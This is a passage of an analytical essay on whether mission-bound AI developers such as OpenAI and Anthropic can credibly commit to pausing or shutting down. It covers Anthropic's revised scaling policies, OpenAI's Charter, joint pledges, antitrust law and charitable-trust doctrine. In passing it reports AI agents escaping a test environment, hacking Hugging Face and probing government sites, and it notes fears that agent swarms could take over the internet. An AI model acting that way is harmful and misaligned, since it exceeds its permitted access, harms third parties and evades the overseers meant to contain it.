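# Can a mission-bound AI developer credibly commit to shutting itself down?

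## What would it mean for an AI developer to commit to shutting down?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to stop under certain conditions. These promises differ in their conditions and in what the developer would stop doing. A developer may promise to halt the training of a model that proves too dangerous, to keep the model off the market, or to give up its own work and help a competitor. Such a promise is a stop commitment, and the condition that activates it is its trigger.

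These promises matter most at mission-bound developers, companies whose founding documents or controlling body tie them to a public purpose alongside or above profit. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that outside laws did not yet restrain the companies building it, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed its governance. So they looked for ways to restrain themselves. A company that exists for the good of humanity should, by its own standards, be willing to stop if carrying on would defeat that purpose, but its promise to stop may still not be credible. A commitment is credible if others can expect a party to keep it because breaking it would be impossible or would do the party more harm than good.

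### The legal forms

A charity holds its property for a public purpose. It has no shareholders, and in the United States the state attorney general supervises it on the public's behalf. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary investors, but its directors must balance the investors' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. A nonprofit or a trust can also have the power to choose a company's directors. A trust that serves a goal rather than named beneficiaries is called a purpose trust.

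A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic is also a PBC, but no charity controls it. A purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of its board.

A developer's legal form affects what happens to its assets when it closes. A charity's property stays committed to public purposes, while a company's shareholders ordinarily take whatever remains after it has paid its debts. The wording of the mission also affects the case for shutting down. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could in principle serve that mission by letting someone else build AGI. Anthropic's charter describes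 a company that will "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". Development is therefore part of its purpose, and the case for stopping rests largely on the word "responsibly".

### Six meanings of "shutting down"

People use "shutting down" for at least six different acts. One concerns model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the file can copy, sell or delete it.

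| Act | What ends | What can carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing training | Work on making a model more capable, for a time | Sales of existing models, other research |
| Withholding a release | Outsiders' access to a model | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
| Handing work to a rival | The developer's own attempt to build the most advanced systems | The same research elsewhere, and the developer's older products |
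| Winding down the business | Operations: the developer pays its debts, disposes of its assets and releases its staff | The technology, in the hands of whoever acquires it |
| Dissolving the legal entity | The organisation's existence in law | Any business it has already moved to another company |
| Deleting the weights | The developer's copies of a trained model | The company, which can train another, and any copies outside its control |

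Pauses have become fairly common. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, but smaller runs and work on customer products went ahead, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later paused again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic also paused some advanced training, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following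 rogue agent hacks*.

A developer can withdraw a model without shutting itself down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, and it restored worldwide access to the public version on July 1. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) gives two older examples, in which Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay for toxic output and Meta took down its model Galactica for making things up. Both companies continued to build AI afterward.

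We can't infer much from any of this about whether a developer would hand its work to a rival, as OpenAI's 2018 "stop-and-assist" clause envisaged, or shut itself down. A pause leaves a developer's staff, customers and lead over competitors mostly in place, and giving those up permanently is a far bigger sacrifice.

Closing a company also doesn't necessarily remove the danger that prompted the closure. A developer in liquidation would still own its model weights, which buyers would want very much, and a sale could transfer them to a less careful owner. Deleting the weights prevents this only if the developer holds every copy. Once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A promise to "shut down" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the developer will do. Otherwise the developer can choose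 the least demanding option, which will usually be a short pause.

### Why stopping gets harder

A developer usually makes its promise early, when it has few staff, little revenue and almost nothing to lose by stopping. It would have to keep the promise when it is close to building something very powerful, and so very valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. Putting a charity in control does not remove the problem. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the present structure took effect in October 2025, a stake that OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. If the foundation closed the company, it would destroy much of its own wealth.

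Economists call this time inconsistency. The classic account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), gives the example of a government that would prefer no houses on a flood plain. If people do build there, the government's best response is to put up dams and levees. Everyone can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government could prevent this with a law against building on the plain, but not by announcing beforehand that there will be no dams, because nobody would believe it.

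The government in this story never lies, never changes its aims, and always does what is best from that point on, yet it gets a worse result than a fixed rule would have given. Kydland and Prescott showed that choosing afresh each time matches the best plan only if people's earlier decisions do not depend on what they expect the government to do later, or do not affect the outcome. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but if the government allowed this, people would soon invent much less.

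A stop commitment has the same structure. Engineers may join a developer because they trust its promise, donors may give money, and legislators may hold off from regulating. By the time the trigger arrives, the developer has already had these benefits and expects to lose more than it gains by stopping. Its directors may sincerely conclude that if they stop, a less careful rival will get there first, and that the mission therefore requires them to go on. The problem is especially awkward for a mission-bound developer because the public purpose that was supposed to guarantee the stop can also be used to argue against it.

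The usual remedy is to remove the later choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is useless if the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would actually refuse.

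Schelling saw that the seller in his example could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A contract binds someone only as long as the other party refuses to release them, so Schelling suggested betting with so many people that gathering them all to cancel would cost too much. An AI developer's commitment to shut down likewise depends on who holds the promise, and whether the developer, its investors or a government could persuade or pay that person to release the developer from it.

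### A simple test

Suppose that a developer cares only about money. Let G be what it gains by carrying on after the trigger, p the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it, and L the loss if that happens. Breaking the promise is worth G − pL on average, and keeping it is worth nothing extra. Self-interest therefore keeps the promise only when

pL > G.

The reasoning follows the economic theory of crime. Becker (1974) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from any other use of their time and resources.

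In a hypothetical case, a young developer agrees to pay $100 million if it breaks its promise to shut down, and outsiders have an even chance of proving a breach. The expected penalty is $50 million. Continuing to operate would gain the company only $10 million, so the promise holds. Ten years later, continuing is worth $10 billion but the expected penalty is still $50 million, so the same promise is no longer credible. To restore it at the same odds of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion. If the company has only $15 billion to lose, even losing all of it would be a sufficient deterrent only if the chance of punishment rose above two in three.

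A penalty that grows with the developer, such as the loss of a fixed share of its stock, remains a deterrent for longer than a fixed dollar penalty, which matters less as the developer grows.

The inequality leaves out at least three things, one of which is conscience. Directors who believe the next model could kill people will not count its profits as a gain, and G may be negative for them. Conscience can restrain directors, but outsiders cannot inspect it, and directors can be replaced.

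Reputation can also go into L, since a developer known for breaking its word may lose staff and customers. But reputation restrains only those who expect to need it later and whose conduct others can observe accurately, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in a short review of commitment devices. A trigger is likely to be met just when a developer believes it is months away from a decisive lead, and such a developer has little reason to worry about its reputation in ten years.

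The last is physical inability. A developer that has lost its chips or its weights cannot continue, whatever the values of p, L and G. This is the strongest kind of commitment and the hardest to arrange in advance, because the company needs its chips and weights to do business until the shutdown is triggered.

### The four parts of a stop commitment

To have a chance of passing the test, a promise needs a trigger, someone to judge whether the trigger has been met, someone able to enforce that judgment, and a consequence that can be carried out. Perez's theory of stopping addresses similar questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies interrupting it, and whose knowledge counts.

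OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, has a fairly definite trigger. If a model reaches the level the policy calls Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In hacking, that level includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The outside experts in that article thought in July 2026 that OpenAI might already have crossed this threshold. In August, OpenAI wrote of "preliminary evidence" that a different, forthcoming model, Astra, might meet it. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra but let some training continue under tighter security. Readers of the policy could disagree about whether this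 amounted to halting further development.

Other triggers are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, notes that Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. It could therefore stop applying if a rival released an equally dangerous model. Some commitments have a built-in exit. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of "if-then" promises, suggested in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that early ones could lapse when a developer outside the scheme comes close to building something more capable. This is a reasonable protection for a careful company in a race, but it also releases the company when the pressure to continue is greatest. Karnofsky also acknowledged that tests of dangerous capabilities were immature and might soon look ill-conceived, which is a serious argument against binding anyone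 too rigidly to the current tests.

Often no outside judge decides whether an AI company has kept its commitments. AI companies write their own commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the text when they like, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Schelling described how a party that wants to get out of a commitment looks for a reading under which it has kept it. An outside judge makes that harder, if the judge can see the evidence.

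Enforcement is a separate problem, because whoever finds a breach may have no power to act on it. The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that no company can credibly promise to maintain safety standards unless someone outside can enforce them. That is too strong if a charity or trust inside the company's structure has real power and uses it, but public law does not yet offer much of a substitute for that internal enforcement. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping.

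The consequence must be something people can and would carry out. An order to delete weights achieves little once the weights have been published. An order to dissolve a company that employs thousands and serves millions may be lawful and still go unused, because whoever holds the power will hesitate to use it over a doubtful test result. Schelling likewise argued that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. A commitment that starts with a pause and moves towards closure as the evidence mounts requires less of the enforcer at each step, but it also gives the developer more occasions to argue.

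## What have AI developers promised, and what became of the promises?

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the most demanding promise of this kind in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. In its Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stretch of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

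To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to give up its place in the race, and only OpenAI decides whether the promise applies. The example is hard to apply because one forecaster might give a rival a 30% chance of reaching AGI within two years and another might say 60%, and nobody could show at the time which of them was right. OpenAI would also have to conclude that the rival was ahead and careful enough to deserve help. In a close race, a company can nearly always find reasons to doubt either of these things about a competitor.

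OpenAI nevertheless used the clause as evidence of its good intentions. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause and the cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap but left the Charter in place, though the Charter's legal force is uncertain.

In March 2026, critics argued that events had already met the trigger. If AGI is probably less than two years away and a safety-conscious competitor is ahead of OpenAI, then OpenAI's own Charter says it should be helping that competitor. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race against OpenAI. But commercial success is weak evidence that a company is close to AGI, and people disagree about how careful Anthropic is. Shortly before Anthropic's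 stock-market debut in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The critics had a reasonable case, but each of its premises is a matter of opinion, and under the clause only OpenAI's opinion counts.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI's chief executive published on April 26, 2026, omits the promise. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This could describe a joint pause, but Altman didn't say what would trigger one, and he didn't offer to help a rival finish first. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out the omission the next day. Altman also promised to be open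 about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain this change or say whether the new principles replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI has neither carried out the promise nor clearly withdrawn it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was easier to apply. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels and required stronger protections as models became more dangerous. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. In the original wording, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The pause covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic's RSP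 v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks at an acceptable level.

Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy, but it did publish some of its lapses. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The second lapse matters more, because if a test underestimates a model, Anthropic may not notice that the model has reached a trigger. Anthropic thought the risk in these cases was minimal.

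On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

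Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy set out the safeguards that Anthropic thinks every leading developer should have, but the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that nobody could specify far in advance which tests and protections would be right, and that its earlier lists of required controls had been too rigid.

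People connected with Anthropic gave similar explanations to the press. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death. His plan works because he can't free himself, and the board member was objecting to the same kind of constraint, which would have made Anthropic's promise credible.

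Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything, which goes too far, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy and changed the text before the trigger arrived instead of ignoring it afterward. But anyone who had relied on the promise to pause, for instance by taking a job there, had relied on Anthropic not changing it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had discovered that its old promise would make the world less safe or had simply found the promise burdensome, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on a promise that its maker can edit.

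Version 3.0 kept some duty to delay. In an appendix, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it defined at the time as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic would do | Would it delay its own work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
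| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most important case. Anthropic also warned that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in.

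Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers impose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic weakened its promise but somewhat improved the scrutiny of its decisions. Since version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, the trust can request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

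Anthropic did not restore the pause. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which it could hardly need a policy to do. The next notable change was to the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8 and still listed as the current version on December 2, repeats the February reasoning almost word for word. In November, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before going public. Under the 2023 wording, readers would have asked at once whether training had to stop, but the present wording lets Anthropic activate part of the policy and keep training.

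### What rivals' conduct does to a promise

Other developers' policies also take competitors into account. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI also decided to stop testing models before release for some dangers of persuasion and manipulation (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

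Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a looser clause in its Frontier Safety Framework. The company describes some of its safeguards there as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they do society little good unless everyone adopts them. Whether Google DeepMind follows its own protocols may therefore depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework has no procedure comparable to OpenAI's for deciding that others have fallen short.

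The wording matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is much of the time. OpenAI needs evidence of a rival's carelessness before it may relax its safeguards, so they stay in place when that evidence is missing. Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's design is better on this point, but it still allows safeguards to weaken gradually. If a rival has very weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own a long way and remain the more protective of the two, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its own in response.

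### Promises made together

If the problem with one developer stopping is that others continue, an obvious remedy is for all of them to make a promise together. Developers have tried this at least twice.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, and this commitment to stop has no exception for what rivals do.

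Many of the signatories did publish frameworks, and the review of twelve developers that found the loophole in Meta's trigger mostly covers these frameworks. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company that is about to cross one can change it. The Seoul text provides no judge who could object and no penalty. No signatory is known to have abandoned a model because of the Seoul text.

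The Seoul promise is also hard to reconcile with what some signatories wrote later. Anthropic's current policy allows for the company going ahead even when the industry's models, including its own, pose a high risk, because its own contribution is relatively small. Anthropic could make this consistent with the Seoul promise only by counting just the risk it adds to what others already create when it defines intolerable risk. Under that definition, a very dangerous model could count as tolerable if equally dangerous ones already existed.

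The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is even vaguer. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's coverage, reports that the signatories effectively pledged to develop frontier AI responsibly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

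A promise to develop something responsibly concerns how the work is done, so a company could keep it for decades without ever stopping.

### Does one developer's exit make things worse?

Developers who weaken a promise nearly always justify it by arguing that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead and put the public in more danger than before.

The argument for staying in the race can be right. In a hypothetical race between two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one builds AGI first and 20% if the careless one does. The careful developer has a 60% chance of winning. While both compete, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. If the careful developer quits, the risk rises to 20%, so a company that cared only about preventing catastrophe would stay in.

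But those figures assume that neither company behaves differently because of the other. Suppose instead that competition makes both cut corners, so that their risks are 12% and 30% and the overall risk is about 19%. If the careless developer would take more time without a competitor and bring its risk down to 15%, the careful developer does more good by leaving. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the people best placed to estimate them work for companies that would lose a great deal by stopping.

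Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and market pressure pushes others to copy them, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also thinks that a company that isn't in the lead can still push others to adopt good practices, though less strongly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic induces its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

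Another objection is that the same reasoning excuses every developer. Each can point to the others, so none ever has to stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. This is roughly what has happened. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Both may be sincere, but each company's work is part of the other's reason for continuing.

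The argument about careless rivals gives OpenAI no reason to drop its stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI would be handing its lead to a project it had already judged to be careful. If anything, the argument favors keeping the clause, since two careful developers working together should be better able to stay ahead of a careless one.

The most constructive reply is that a developer can promise to stop if the others stop. Whether that works depends on what each developer wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Some developers may instead be in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to one developer.

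| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| It continues and the rival stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 1 | 1 |
| It stops and the rival continues | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer always gains 1 by continuing, so its conditional promise is worthless unless it would lose more than 1 by breaking it. This is the previous section's test, pL > G, with G = 1. A company that cares mainly about profit is likely to be in this position.

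In the assurance game, the developer wants to stop and is held back only by the fear of stopping alone. Let q be the chance that its rival will stop. Stopping is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so stopping is better whenever q is above one half. The developer will therefore stop without any threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that its rival will stop too. Companies that are sincere about their missions should be closer to this case, and for them a conditional promise backed by good inspection could be enough. But a company that would rather continue even if its rival stopped has good reason to claim that it only fears stopping alone.

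### Attempts to slow down together

In 2026, more people in the industry began to call for a conditional slowdown. On July 28, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by then. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not promise to use it. Still, a slowdown would interrupt their own work, so the number who signed suggests that part of the industry would stop if it could trust others to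 do the same.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable but no better behaved agents could take over the entire internet.

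Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with the same sort of access as employees, to check whether it kept its commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. By the end of November, Anthropic had let in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The promise was modest and Anthropic kept it quickly. It may prove more useful than a grander one, because a conditional stop can't work unless someone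 can see what each company is doing. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to the essay. Altman had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow down, Axios reported. Karpf asked why the companies should set the pace at all. A chief executive whose company is ahead has an interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead, so it is fair to want someone else to design the slowdown.

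On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if safety and security were not good enough by January. News reports differ on what it delayed. Nolan and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both describe a delay in training, while Johnson describes a delay in public release and limits on employees' use. No promise required the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to think the delay expensive.

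Amodei also called for a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, and the difference roughly indicates how much it is willing to do alone. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the broadest commitment to stop that anyone at Anthropic has made since February, but it depends on the people who would have to stop changing their minds about whether AI can be built safely.

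An agreement between developers to slow down may also be illegal. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and agreements to hold back products or limit output are classic examples. Good motives are a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers who defended a pause by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. An agreement on technical safety standards would be easier to defend than one on the pace of research, since courts have long tolerated standards that leave companies free to compete.

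OpenAI's Charter has the same difficulty. A "case-by-case agreement" to stop competing with another company is, on its face, an agreement between competitors not to compete. A public offer to stop if others stop also carries some risk, because a regulator could treat it as an invitation to collude. A company that stops on its own faces much less legal risk, but developers say they can't take that option.

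The government can remove most of this obstacle. Companies may lawfully ask it for a rule that binds them all, as the employees did in their letter, and obeying such a rule is not a conspiracy. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act gives them a defense against antitrust claims for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By November, as Johnson reported, he was suggesting that Congress let a federal standards center decide when a pause is warranted. Developers would then no longer make that decision, so they could not release themselves from the promise.

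## What does the law do when a charity's purpose becomes impossible or harmful?

OpenAI and Anthropic could weaken their promises to stop because nobody outside the companies could hold them to the original wording. The people who run a charity have less freedom, because they hold its property for a stated purpose and can't keep the property while dropping the purpose. But courts have spent centuries keeping charitable property in use, and when a purpose fails they usually look for a new one. So although a charity controls OpenAI, the law wouldn't necessarily shut OpenAI down if its work began to defeat the charity's purpose.

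### How a court redirects charitable property

A charitable trust can last forever, but its founder can't foresee which diseases will disappear or which laws will change. If the trust's original purpose fails, courts can redirect its property to a similar purpose through a power called cy-près. The name comes from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

*A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) sets out the traditional steps of cy pres. The court checks that the trust is charitable in law. It then asks whether the donor had a general charitable intention, meaning a wish to support a broader cause than the one named in the gift. The named purpose must also have been unlawful from the start, or have become impossible or impracticable. If these conditions are met, the court chooses a new purpose that fits the donor's broader aim as closely as possible.

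If the donor had no general charitable intention, the trust failed and the property went back to the donor or, more often, to the donor's estate. Relatives therefore had reason to argue that the donor had cared only about the named purpose. Donors rarely said whether they had a broader intention, so judges had to infer it. Magallanes explains in *Beyond Donor Intent* that judges looked at the wording of the gift, how long the donor meant it to last, and whether the donor had arranged for the property to go elsewhere.

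The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that American states can adopt, made it easier to redirect charitable property in 2000. *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*, by Tait, quotes section 413 as applying when a charitable purpose becomes "unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful". A court may then change or end the trust by sending the property to a use consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. The trust does not fail, and the property does not go back to the donor or the donor's heirs. According to Lopez, the section presumes a general charitable intention unless someone disproves it, and drops the requirement that the new purpose be as near as possible to the old one.

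By 2015, thirty-one states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Code. Tait's list of them does not include California or Delaware, whose attorneys general supervise OpenAI's charity. Section 413 is therefore a better guide to the direction of American law than to what a court would do with OpenAI.

A donor can plan for failure with a gift over, a clause naming who receives the property if the first purpose fails. If the recipient is not a charity, Section 413 lets such a clause prevail over cy-près only if the property is to return to a living donor, or if the trust is younger than a set age when the clause takes effect. That age is 21 years in the versions published by the Montana Legislature (2013) and the Vermont Legislature, but 50 years in the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* (2003).

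Suppose a founder creates a trust for AI research in 2020 and directs that its property go to a private company if the research becomes impossible. In a state with the 21-year limit, the company would receive the property if this happened in 2035. If it happened in 2045, a court could redirect the property to another charity. The section sets no such deadline when the clause names a charity.

### Why a better use is not enough

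A charity's purpose can become much less worthwhile without failing. Justia's *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, the report of an 1867 Massachusetts case, gives the traditional rule that a court may not change a charitable gift for reasons of "policy or convenience" if it can carry out the gift as the donor directed.

The best-known modern test of this rule is the Buck Trust litigation in California. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left stock worth about $7 million to help people in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. By 1980 it was worth more than $260 million, according to Magallanes. The trustee asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties, but the attorney general and several local charities objected. In 1986 the trial judge refused to apply cy-près, ruling that a purpose does not become impracticable just because the money could do more good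 elsewhere. A settlement kept the fund tied to charities operating in Marin, though they could also serve people outside the county.

A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Magallanes thinks the narrow result served the public badly. The later addition of "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près gives trustees in a similar position a better argument. But the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, applies this ground only to the extent that spending all the property on the named purpose would be wasteful. That helps a charity with far more money than its purpose can absorb, but does little for someone who argues that an AI charity should close because its money would save more lives if spent on malaria.

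A court can use a different power, called deviation, to change how a trust operates without changing its purpose. It can do so if obeying the donor's instructions is impossible or illegal, or if unforeseen circumstances mean that obeying them would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. Nobody has to prove that the donor had a general charitable intention. In 2004, for example, a Pennsylvania judge let the Barnes Foundation move its art collection to central Philadelphia and continue teaching people about art, although its founder had ordered that the pictures stay where he had hung them.

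Lopez notes that courts have struggled to distinguish deviation from cy-près. For example, the founder of an AI charity might have told it to train its own models. A court could lift that instruction through deviation if training is a means to a wider goal, but it would need grounds for cy-près if training is the goal itself.

### What happens when a charity has won

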